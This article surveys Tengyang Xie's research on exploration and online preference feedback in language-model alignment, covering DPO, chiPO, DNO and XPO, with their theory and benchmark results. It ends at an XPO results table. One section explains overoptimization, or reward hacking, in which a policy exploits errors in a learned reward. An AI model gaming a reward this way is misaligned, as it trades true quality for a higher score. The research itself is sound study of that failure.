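# Tengyang Xie's views on exploration and online feedback in aligning language models

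## Preference training as a reinforcement learning problem, and Xie's work before 2024

Developers of language models commonly finish a model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or another language model in their place, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial which actions bring the most reward. Its theorists have long studied whether a learner can find good behavior in existing data or must try new things and see how they score, and preference training raises this question again.

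Tengyang Xie and his coauthors have applied that theory to language models. They argue that a fixed set of preferences covers too little of what a model could write, and that improving well beyond the starting model requires new feedback and a training method designed to explore untried responses. Xie is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the UW–Madison Data Science Institute's *Tengyang Xie* page. He published the earlier papers discussed below while at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The record of his views consists of papers, nearly all coauthored. *Past Seminars* also lists a talk by him for 9 November 2021, but it was about learning from fixed data and did not concern language models.

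### From a preference to a training objective

A model receives a prompt and writes two responses, τ and τ′, and a labeler picks the better one. The theory assumes a hidden reward r that gives every response a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that the labeler prefers the first response:

P(τ beats τ′) = exp(r(τ)) / (exp(r(τ)) + exp(r(τ′)))

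The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the first response's reward is one point higher, and about 95% when it is three points higher.

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, and adjusts a policy π, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, follow earlier work in scoring the policy by its KL-regularized reward:

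J_β(π) = E_π[ r(τ) − β log( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) ]

This is the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model, so a larger β penalizes divergence more heavily.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and the reference model writes the good one with probability 0.001. A policy that always writes the good response earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of β × log(1,000), or about 6.9β. At β = 1, the penalty far exceeds the reward, and the best policy under the formula raises the probability of the good response only to about 0.0027. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises it to about 0.96. Xie and his coauthors care mostly about small β, because only a small β allows training to produce responses that the reference model hardly ever writes.

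The first RLHF methods fitted a separate model of r to the preferences and then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate model. It relies on a property of the policy π* that maximizes the KL-regularized reward:

β log( π*(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) = r(τ) − V(prompt)

The term V depends only on the prompt. The best policy's own probabilities therefore encode the reward up to a constant, and the constant cancels when one subtracts the value for one response from the value for another. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair with winner τ₊ and loser τ₋:

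−log σ( β log( π(τ₊) / π_ref(τ₊) ) − β log( π(τ₋) / π_ref(τ₋) ) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and each pair contributes log 2 to the loss. Training lowers the loss by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference model.

This work uses "alignment" narrowly to mean finding a policy that earns a high reward, assuming that the labels reflect the true reward. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for random labeling errors, but not for a labeler who consistently prefers confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones. In that case, r itself ranks the wrong answers higher, and a more efficient algorithm learns to produce them sooner. The penalty offers some protection, and Xie and colleagues call the choice of β important for safety and reliability, but they treat it as a setting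 for each application.

### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so its writing can be described as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. A robot's transitions, by contrast, can be random, since the same command to its wheels can leave it in different places.

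The process is simple, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses that are only ten tokens long. Labelers will see a tiny fraction of them, so it matters a great deal which ones they see.

With offline feedback, labelers judge a fixed set of responses once, before training. In the standard formulation, the reference model wrote those responses. With online feedback, labeling continues during training. In each round, the current policy writes two responses, a labeler ranks them, the ranked pair is added to the dataset, and training updates the policy. Xie and colleagues see a large potential benefit in online feedback because recognizing a good answer is usually easier than producing one. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding it, so a labeler might guide a model to proofs that the labeler could not have written.

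Fresh labels still leave open how the policy comes across such a proof. Passive exploration means sampling from the current policy with nothing that pushes it toward untried responses. Deliberate exploration means changing the training objective or the sampling so that the policy seeks out responses whose labels would be informative. In the two-response example, passive exploration turns up the good response about once in a thousand samples at the start, and until it does no label can favor it. (Xie and his coauthors proved in 2024 that this can make passive exploration fail.)

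### Measuring coverage

Two quantities make the problem precise. Concentrability is how much more likely a policy can make a response than the data distribution does. For data from the reference model it is

C_conc = the maximum, over policies π and responses τ, of π(τ) / π_ref(τ)

A large value means poor coverage. Coverability replaces π_ref with the best data distribution μ that anyone could choose, even one that nobody knows:

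C_cov = the minimum, over distributions μ, of the maximum, over π and τ, of π(τ) / μ(τ)

In the example, the reference model gives the good response probability 0.001, and a policy that always writes that response gives it probability 1, so concentrability is 1,000. A uniform distribution gives each response probability 0.5, which no policy can exceed by more than a factor of 2, so coverability is at most 2.

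Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that coverability also equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy under consideration gives each one. If one policy always writes the good response and another always writes the bad one, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If every policy instead gives the good response a probability between 0.001 and 0.5, the bad one gets between 0.5 and 0.999, and the sum is 0.5 + 0.999, or about 1.5. The sum is lower when the policies overlap more. This is encouraging for language models, because a restricted family of policies can have a coverability far below the number of possible responses.

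### What fixed data can support

Xie's 2020 work studied learning when no new data can be collected. The learner has a batch of records, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From these it must estimate Q*, the best total future reward obtainable after taking a given action in a given state. If it knew Q* exactly, it could act perfectly by picking the highest-valued action at every step. The classical method, Fitted Q-Iteration, repeatedly fits a new estimate to the observed reward plus the old estimate of future reward from the next state. Errors compound with each repetition, and the upper bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon (roughly, the number of steps that matter).

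Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed two methods that directly minimize the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimated value and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. They showed that the reward lost by acting on an estimate is at most the horizon times the sum of two average Bellman errors, one over the states that the resulting policy visits and one over the states that the competing policy visits. With a horizon of 100 steps, the multiplier is on the order of 100, compared with 10,000 in the older analysis.

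The Bellman error is hard to estimate when the next state is random, because squaring the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on a single sample counts the randomness as error. One of the two methods uses a second family of functions to estimate this excess and subtracts it. The other avoids squaring and reweights the data to resemble what each candidate policy would encounter. This difficulty doesn't arise in text generation, where the current text and the chosen token determine the next state, and that helped Xie and his coauthors when they later interpreted DPO as an approximation of Q*.

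Neither method overcomes poor coverage. The number of samples the first method needs grows in proportion to an averaged form of concentrability, which is also 1,000 in the two-response example because the good response makes up a thousandth of the data.

A year later Xie turned to a setting that looks more like the training of a language model. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave the learner a reference policy and also let it try any other policy. They assumed finitely many states (S), actions (A) and steps (H), and rewards that the learner observes directly. They measured the reference policy by a less demanding version of concentrability, C, which compares it only with the best policy. C is the largest factor by which the best policy is more likely than the reference policy to reach a given state and take a given action there.

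Such a learner has two obvious strategies. It can run the reference policy, collect the results and learn from them with pessimism, which means distrusting whatever the data covers poorly. For high accuracy, this takes about H³SC/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, a bound that Xie and colleagues were the first to reach. Or it can ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch with optimism, which means acting on the most favorable estimate consistent with the data. This takes about H³SA/ε² episodes.

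In the worst case, no mixture of the two approaches can beat both. The paper proves that every algorithm needs at least the order of H³S·min{C, A}/ε² episodes. The proof uses problems in which the best action is always among the first few, and the reference policy picks among those few at random. Knowing the reference policy leaves the learner with fewer actions to consider, but it must still test each one. In the two-response example, C is 1,000 and A is 2, so the learner does better to start from scratch. The episode counts are of little use for language, where S would include every possible partial text.

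A mixture does help when the reference policy is good only for the early steps. The paper's hybrid algorithm follows the reference policy for those steps and explores optimistically for the rest. It then learns the early steps pessimistically from reference data. With 100 steps, 20 actions, and a reference policy with C = 2 for the first 90 steps, the hybrid's bound is about a tenth of the bound for exploring from scratch, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Choosing actions at random for the last ten steps and learning from the resulting data could raise concentrability to the order of 20¹⁰, around ten trillion. So a good starting policy can save a lot of exploration, but mainly where it already acts roughly correctly.

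### Exploring without a map

That left the case in which the starting policy is poor but good data could exist. Someone who knew the ideal distribution could sample from it and apply an offline method. In their 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues showed that the existence of such a distribution helps even a learner who does not know it. They analyzed GOLF, an existing algorithm from Jin and colleagues (2021). GOLF keeps every value estimate whose squared Bellman error on past data is small, picks the one that predicts the most reward, and acts on it. The reward is high if the prediction is right, and otherwise the new data exposes the error. Over T rounds, the total shortfall against the best policy grows as H√(C_cov·T), up to logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the function family, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds.

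The proof limits how often new experience can differ sharply from what the learner expects. At first, past policies have visited each state and action too rarely for the data to be informative. Summed over all states and actions, these initial phases add at most about 2C_cov to the regret at each step of the process. After that, small errors on past data imply small errors on what the policy does next. The bound does not depend on the size of the state space. In a video game, for example, the learner may see millions of distinct screens, but if a few hidden game states determine what happens, coverability depends only on those hidden states.

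The result requires coverage of every policy under consideration. Data that covers only the best policy can be enough for a pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset, as in the 2021 paper, but the existence of such data does not indicate whether a problem is easy to explore. It exists for every problem, because following the best policy would generate it. Xie and colleagues also showed that covering only the Bellman errors is not enough, by constructing problems that meet this condition and still require exponentially many attempts.

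Their positive theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the family of value estimates is closed under the Bellman update. This means that the reward plus the estimated value of the next state is always another member of the family. The paper left open whether it is enough for the family to contain Q*. The theorem also bounds only the number of samples, not the amount of computation. In every round, GOLF must search all the estimates that fit the data for the most optimistic one, and Xie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such searches are computationally intractable for general function families.

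## Fixed preference data, repeated feedback and the limits of both, 2024

In 2024 Xie and his coauthors applied this theory to language models, using fixed data in some papers and new feedback in others. They worked on fixed data because it is often all a developer has. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that online feedback reduces the problem they study, but call collecting it "costly and impractical in many settings."

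### Getting more from fixed data

In overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, the policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of its responses falls. The learned reward is accurate only for responses like those in the data. For other responses it is a guess, so a policy that maximizes it will drift toward responses whose estimated reward is too high. DPO has the same weakness because its policy doubles as a reward estimate.

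The KL penalty is supposed to stop this drift, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a probability changes. For a policy that always writes the once-in-a-thousand response from the earlier example, the divergence is about 6.9. For a once-in-a-million response, it only doubles to 13.8, although the data contains a thousandth as many examples of that response.

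Huang and colleagues proved that a different measure, the χ²-divergence, tracks the uncertainty better. It grows with the ratio π/π_ref itself, and is about 500 for the first response and 500,000 for the second. If the reward estimate has a typical error of e on the data, its average error under a new policy is at most on the order of e × √(1 + χ²-divergence). This bound is about 22 times e in the first case and 700 times e in the second.

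Their algorithm, χPO, puts this measure into the DPO loss by changing one function. With z = π(τ)/π_ref(τ), DPO represents the reward of a response as β log z, up to a constant, and χPO represents it as

β (z + log z)

The logarithm remains because the derivation requires every response to keep some probability. The added z limits how far the policy can move. Suppose β is 0.1, one response keeps its original probability, and another has a learned reward one point higher. DPO then multiplies the second response's probability by about 22,000, and χPO by about 9. This limit is a form of pessimism, since the policy gives little weight to high reward estimates for responses the data hardly covers, and it requires no separate estimate of uncertainty.

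Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has four responses. The reference model produces a safe response, with reward ½, half of the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled pairs. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but which is which must be learned from the data. A fourth response, with reward 0, takes up the remaining probability. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the algorithm may then assign the high reward to the wrong one. With that error and β = 0.05, a DPO policy produces the zero-reward rare response about 96% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.02, far below the reference model's 0.25. A χPO policy with the same error and β produces that response about 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is about 0.50.

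DPO users had already noticed that training can lower the probability of the preferred responses, and the example reproduces this. The safe response is preferred in most of its comparisons with the common worthless one, yet its probability falls from 50% to about 4% because DPO shifts probability to the unseen response. A larger β helps somewhat, with the bad response getting about 13% at β = 0.1, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate problem on which DPO fails at every β.

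The general guarantee compares χPO with any other policy one might have wanted. Leaving out factors for the reward range, the shortfall is at most on the order of

√( C · log|Π| / n )

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and C is the average of π/π_ref for the comparison policy. The equivalent bounds for DPO depend on the worst C among all the policies, so a single badly covered policy can spoil them. The omitted factors are large, since they grow exponentially with the reward range. The best β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and a default choice gives a bound with C² in place of C.

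χPO therefore does about as well as the best policy that the data covers well. It can't find a good response that the data leaves out, and in the four-response problem no method could reliably pick the better of the two rare responses without seeing either. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), another paper on fixed data that Xie coauthored, pursues pessimism by training the policy against a critic that scores it as harshly as the preferences allow. Starting from a version of Mistral-7B that averaged 60.1 on six benchmarks, it reached 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO.

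### Labeling new responses in rounds

To go beyond the data, someone has to label new responses. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, did this at scale while Xie was at Microsoft Research. They also dropped the assumption that every response has a reward. Labelers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards can express such a cycle. (Huang and colleagues later proved that for preferences of this kind, no offline method can have a guarantee like χPO's.)

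Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) replaces the reward with a win rate. In round t, the value r_t of a response is the probability that a labeler prefers it to a response drawn from the current policy. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(τ) ∝ π_t(τ) · exp( r_t(τ) / η )

where η controls the size of the step. At η = 0.1, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons gains a factor of about 20 over one that wins 50%. Win rates change as the policy improves, so the algorithm computes them again in every round. Rosset and colleagues proved that the average of the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no competitor beats more than half of the time.

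Nobody can compute exact win rates over all possible responses, so the practical version approximates them. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to every prompt in a large batch. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, scores these responses along with one of its own. The algorithm keeps only pairs with a large difference in score and trains on them with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference instead of the original model. It then starts the next round with the updated policy.

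Rosset and colleagues applied this to Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts. That was a record for a model of its size in April 2024, and higher than the score of one older version of GPT-4. However, GPT-4-Turbo labeled the training data and contributed responses to it, and was also the opponent and standard judge in the benchmark, so some of the gain may have come from Orca-2.5 becoming more like GPT-4-Turbo.

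Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented the practical version and tested it on two other models, with GPT-4o as labeler, judge and opponent. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The method therefore carries over to other models, but much of the benefit seems to have come from imitating a stronger model. Llama's score was at least 6 points lower without GPT-4o's responses among the candidates, while varying the number of the policy's responses per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most about 2 points. Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

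In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, again including Xie, tried to separate the effects of two features of preference fine-tuning. The first was on-policy sampling, or training on responses that the current policy has just written. The second was what they call a negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of bad responses, as the DPO loss does for the rejected response in each pair. They compared methods on small artificial problems and on full-size language models. Methods with either feature generally beat those that only imitate good responses, and combining the two helped further. Their explanation is that both features let a policy concentrate quickly on a few high-reward responses, while imitation spreads probability over all the good ones.

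Both ingredients mattered a great deal when the reference model rarely wrote good responses, but supervised training on fixed data could be enough when it already wrote them often. In these experiments, a reward model learned from the original preferences scored the new responses, so on-policy sampling helped without new preference labels. Part of the advantage of online methods therefore does not come from new information about what people prefer.

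A more direct test came from Meta a year later, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training responses. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the fully online runs, the model writing them was updated at every training step, and in the semi-online runs, every 5, 10 or 100 steps. A fixed reward model ranked the answers to chat prompts, and a program checked the answers to math problems.

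On AlpacaEval 2.0, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, updating every 10 steps to 81.6%, and updating at every step to 83.1%. Scores were lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but offline DPO (38.3%) was still far behind the other DPO variants (around 60%). On 500 math problems, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while all the semi-online and online methods raised it to between 57% and 59%. Updating every 100 steps worked as well on math as updating at every step, which supports DNO's choice to work in large batches.

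This is strong evidence that a policy should be trained on its own recent responses. Every run in Meta's comparison used passive exploration, so the comparison doesn't show that training must also deliberately seek out unusual responses.

### When new samples repeat the old ones

Xie and colleagues based their case for deliberate exploration on a proof in their 2024 paper on Exploratory Preference Optimization. The proof uses a prompt with only two possible responses, a good one worth 1 and a worse one worth ½. The reference model writes the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small. The learner runs online DPO, which applies the DPO loss after each round of online feedback to all the labels collected so far.

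If both draws produce the worse response, the label carries no information. The two terms in the DPO loss cancel, so every policy has the same loss of log 2 and nothing in the loss moves the policy away from the reference model. The next round samples from the same model and will probably draw the same response twice again. Xie and colleagues proved that, with a probability of roughly 37%, this continues for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, during which the policy's KL-regularized reward stays at least 1/8 below the best possible.

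| β | How often the reference model writes the good response | Rounds that can pass without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Each row of the table has a different reference model. If a fixed reference model writes the good response once in a thousand times, that response first appears after about 500 rounds on average, whatever β is. But β determines which responses are worth reaching. In this construction, a policy that always writes the good response incurs a penalty of exactly 1/8 at every β, so its value is 7/8, compared with about ½ for the reference model. As β shrinks, rarer responses become worth the penalty, and sampling takes longer to find them.

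Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the weakness of offline training. Here the learner samples from its current policy and still makes no progress, so Meta's results don't contradict the proof. The problem is also easy for a learner that explores, since choosing between the two responses at random would probably lead to a comparison of them within a few rounds.

Still, this is a worst case, built on a reference model that almost never gives the good response. The theorem requires β to be below about 0.087, and developers often use 0.1, although β matters only relative to the size of the rewards. The learner also chooses between only two policies, the reference model and the best one, and it stays with the reference model when they tie. More important, with only two possible responses, the learner has nothing to learn from until the good one appears. A language model writes many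 different imperfect answers, and labels that favor the better of two flawed proofs may make a correct proof more likely before the model has written one. The theorem shows that passive exploration can fail badly, but how often it fails in ordinary training has to be measured.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give the best theoretical case for passive exploration. Earlier analyses treated the reference model's coverage as fixed, but Kim and colleagues analyze how coverage changes during online DPO without an exploration bonus. Once the first batch of labels is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target than the reference model was. Its responses therefore cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor in each round, down to a floor that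 depends on the batch size.

Online DPO can need far fewer labeled pairs than offline training. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, R be the largest distance between the two in the model's parameters, and ε be the acceptable error. Offline training needs on the order of C/ε² labeled pairs, while online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million pairs offline and about half a million online, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

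Their measure of coverage also allows for learning from imperfect answers. It depends on whether the sampled responses vary in the same features as the target's responses, so C can be much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities. The theory relies on a simple family of policies in which a fixed list of features determines every probability, and on labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

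The two analyses disagree less than they first seem to. Kim and colleagues need a first batch of at least about C pairs, and they cite Xie and colleagues' proof that no method sampling from the starting model can avoid this. If C is a few thousand, a developer can collect the batch, and passive exploration is enough from there. If C is in the billions, the improvement never begins. For that case, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the responses from a fixed distribution designed in advance to cover every feature, which removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. But designing it means optimizing over all possible responses to each prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text. Xie and his coauthors had instead built the incentive to explore into the DPO loss.

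## DPO as an approximation of Q*, and the exploration bonus built on it

DPO is based on an equation that relates the optimal policy's probabilities to the reward of a whole response. Exploratory Preference Optimization, a paper by Xie and colleagues, derives this equation one token at a time. The derivation also covers policies that are not yet optimal, and it led to an exploration bonus that adds only one term to the DPO loss.

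### From token probabilities to Q*

Let s be the prompt plus the text so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding it. Here Q*(s, a) counts the KL penalties on later tokens as well as the rewards. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor that grows with Q*:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

V*(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β), summed over all tokens, and it is also the highest KL-regularized reward obtainable from s onward. Because the transitions are deterministic, Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′), with V* = 0 once the response is complete. Taking logarithms gives, for each token,

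β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

When one adds these equations up over a response, the value of every intermediate text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt, s₁, remains:

β log( π*(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) = r(τ) − V*(s₁)

Suppose the reference model gives two one-token responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. Then V* = 0.5 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × e²) ≈ 0.247, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.549 and 0.451. For the second response, β times the log of the optimal probability over the reference probability is 0.5 × log(0.451/0.1) ≈ 0.753, which matches the reward minus V*, 1 − 0.247. For the first, both quantities are −0.247.

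A policy in the middle of training is not optimal, but one can always write its probabilities in the same form, with some estimate f in place of Q*. The same steps then leave a remainder:

β log( π_f(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) = r(τ) − V_f(s₁) + Σ [ f(s, a) − r(s, a) − V_f(s′) ]

Each term in the sum is the Bellman error for one token. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so V_f(s₁) cancels. The policy's implied reward difference is then the true difference plus the difference between the two sums of Bellman errors. Fitting the preference labels shrinks this second difference. In this sense DPO approximates Q* without training a separate value function.

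For instance, suppose the choice above comes at the second token of a longer response. The first token is either x, which leads to that choice, or y, which ends the response with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The correct Q* for x is 0.247. If the policy's probabilities correspond to an estimate of 0.5, the Bellman error is 0.253, and the implied reward difference between the best response and y is 1.253 instead of 1. The policy then predicts that labelers will prefer the best response to y 78% of the time, but they prefer it 73% of the time. With enough labels on whole responses, this mistake is detectable even though nobody grades the first token.

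Labels constrain only the sum of the token-level errors in each response, so an overestimate at one token can offset an underestimate at another. If these sums are equal for every response to the prompt, the policy is still optimal. But the labels don't constrain the errors on responses that nobody has sampled, which can be of any size.

Rafailov and colleagues showed in *From r to Q\** (2024) that DPO estimates Q* when one treats each token as an action. Xie and colleagues extended the result to any decision process with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, and used it to bound the number of labels a learner needs. If the transitions were random, the values would no longer cancel within an individual response, so the result does not cover a model that converses with a person whose replies are unpredictable.

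### The XPO algorithm

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) starts from the reference model with no labels and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a prompt. Sample one response, τ, from the current policy and another, τ̃, from the reference model.
2. Ask the labeler which is better, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus α Σ log π(τ̃), where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far.
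4. Use that policy in the next round.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy with the highest KL-regularized reward from any round. The added term is the exploration bonus, and α sets its weight. With α = 0, XPO differs from online DPO only in that it takes the second response from the reference model.

The bonus makes the reference model's responses less likely. This amounts to optimism because the identity can be rearranged as V*(s₁) = r(τ̃) − β log(π*(τ̃)/π_ref(τ̃)) for any response τ̃. Replacing π* with the current policy gives the value that the policy implies for the prompt. Training cannot change r(τ̃) or π_ref(τ̃), so the implied value rises only if the policy makes τ̃ less likely.

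In the one-token example, let τ̃ be the familiar response with reward 0. A policy that still writes τ̃ 90% of the time implies a value of 0, while the optimal policy implies the correct value, 0.247. A policy that writes τ̃ only 25% of the time implies 0.640, as if the other response were about 1.65 points better instead of 1. Acting on such an estimate exposes any error in it, as with GOLF, and the DPO loss then corrects the policy.

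The bonus also solves the two-response problem on which online DPO can stall. Any positive α breaks the tie between the policies in favor of the one that writes the worse response less often, so XPO would normally switch to the best policy after one round. This problem is unusually easy, though, because there is only one alternative to try. A real model has countless unfamiliar responses, and the bonus doesn't indicate which of them are good. The policy may first shift toward nonsense, which labels must then rule out.

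### How many labels XPO needs

The proof splits a policy's shortfall against the best policy into two parts. The first is the average of β log π − β log π* over the reference model's responses, which is negative for an optimistic policy. The second is the policy's average reward error on its own responses minus its average reward error on the reference model's. For the policy that writes the familiar response 25% of the time, the parts are about −0.33 and 0.42, which add up to a shortfall of 0.09. The bonus keeps the first part low, and labels reduce the second. As in the 2022 paper, coverability links errors on past data to errors on new responses.

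After T rounds, the shortfall of XPO's best policy is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T )

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the rewards, and V_max is the largest size of β log(π/π_ref) for any policy and response. Coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of C_cov·log|Π|/ε² rounds if these ranges stay fixed. Neither the reference model's coverage nor exp(1/β) appears in the bound. Xie and colleagues also proved that labeling in large batches reduces the number of policy updates from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε.

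The theorem assumes that the best policy is among those considered, that each round finds the exact minimum of the objective, and that α has the right value, which depends on the unknown C_cov. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so its guarantee does not cover labelers who consistently overrate some kind of response.

The exponential factor is a serious limitation. It multiplies the shortfall, so the required number of labels grows with the square of the factor, exp(4R_max). That is about 55 when the best response is one point better than the worst, and about 485 million when it is five points better. Xie and colleagues called this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid it.

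Their explanation is that comparisons with a much worse response carry little information. A response five points better than the reference model's wins 99.3% of the time, and one six points better wins 99.8%, so telling the two apart takes many labels. XPO keeps comparing new responses with the reference model's, even as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of sampling with iterative DPO, which runs online DPO in a few large batches. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 89.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% when both training responses came from the current policy.

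Xie and colleagues warn that always sampling both responses from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when β is small, so it isn't a general solution. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, instead draws the second response from a fixed source, which it periodically replaces with the improved policy. Its bonus favors a high predicted win rate against that source rather than a high predicted reward. Each stage improves on the last by at least a roughly constant amount until the source is good enough, so about R_max stages suffice. The number of labels grows with R_max⁷, a factor of about 78,000 when rewards span five points. The main theorem assumes that preferences are linear in known features and that β is very small.

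### The cost of computation

The theorem bounds the number of labels needed, but not the amount of computation. The bonus makes the training objective non-convex even for simple policies, so an optimizer may settle on a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

Foster, a coauthor of XPO, later wrote *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) with Mhammedi and Rohatgi. They note that nobody knows whether XPO's objective can be minimized in polynomial time, even for simple policies and few possible responses. They also count the labels a learner requests separately from the responses it samples. XPO needs few labels even when the reference model covers the best policy poorly. But any algorithm that can use the reference model only by sampling from it must, in the worst case,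 draw about as many samples as the best policy's concentrability, or exp(R_max/β) if that is smaller. If the reference model writes the necessary response once in a million times, the learner may need about a million samples, even if labelers judge only a small share of them.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses extra samples from the reference model to narrow the search and requests few labels. Its computation grows only polynomially with concentrability. Foster and colleagues conclude that methods like XPO, which change only the training objective, cannot match this in polynomial time, though results of this kind usually depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. A good starting model therefore still matters, because exploration can make up for a poor one with few labels but needs much more computation to do so.

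Exploring at each token can be more efficient. If a good response has ten tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in a thousand. Foster and colleagues proved that the efficiency of token-level exploration can depend on the per-token probability rather than that of the whole response, provided that the KL-regularized Q* is linear in known features.

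### Whether the bonus is optimistic

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented similar bonuses in the same week as the XPO preprint. Both treat a whole response as a single action. According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang's group gave no bound on the number of labels, and Cen's bound covers only linear problems and depends exponentially on the KL penalty.

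Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind those two methods. The theory defines the bonus as the highest KL-regularized reward that any policy could earn under the learned reward. Preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so a learner can raise this bonus by adding the same amount to every reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. Li and colleagues proved that training with this bonus gives the same policies as training without it.

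XPO's bonus doesn't have this flaw, because it acts directly on the probabilities of the reference model's responses. Li and colleagues count it as a special case of their General Exploratory Bonus, along with the versions that the other two groups used in practice. For a bonus to be optimistic, they require it to push harder toward responses that earlier policies generated less often, with the reference model standing in for those policies. This condition concerns only the direction of the push and does not bound the number of labels.

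### Tests on language models

In the May 2024 preprint of XPO, Xie and colleagues ran three rounds each of XPO and iterative DPO on a version of Llama-3-8B, with another language model as the labeler. Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval 2, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
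| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
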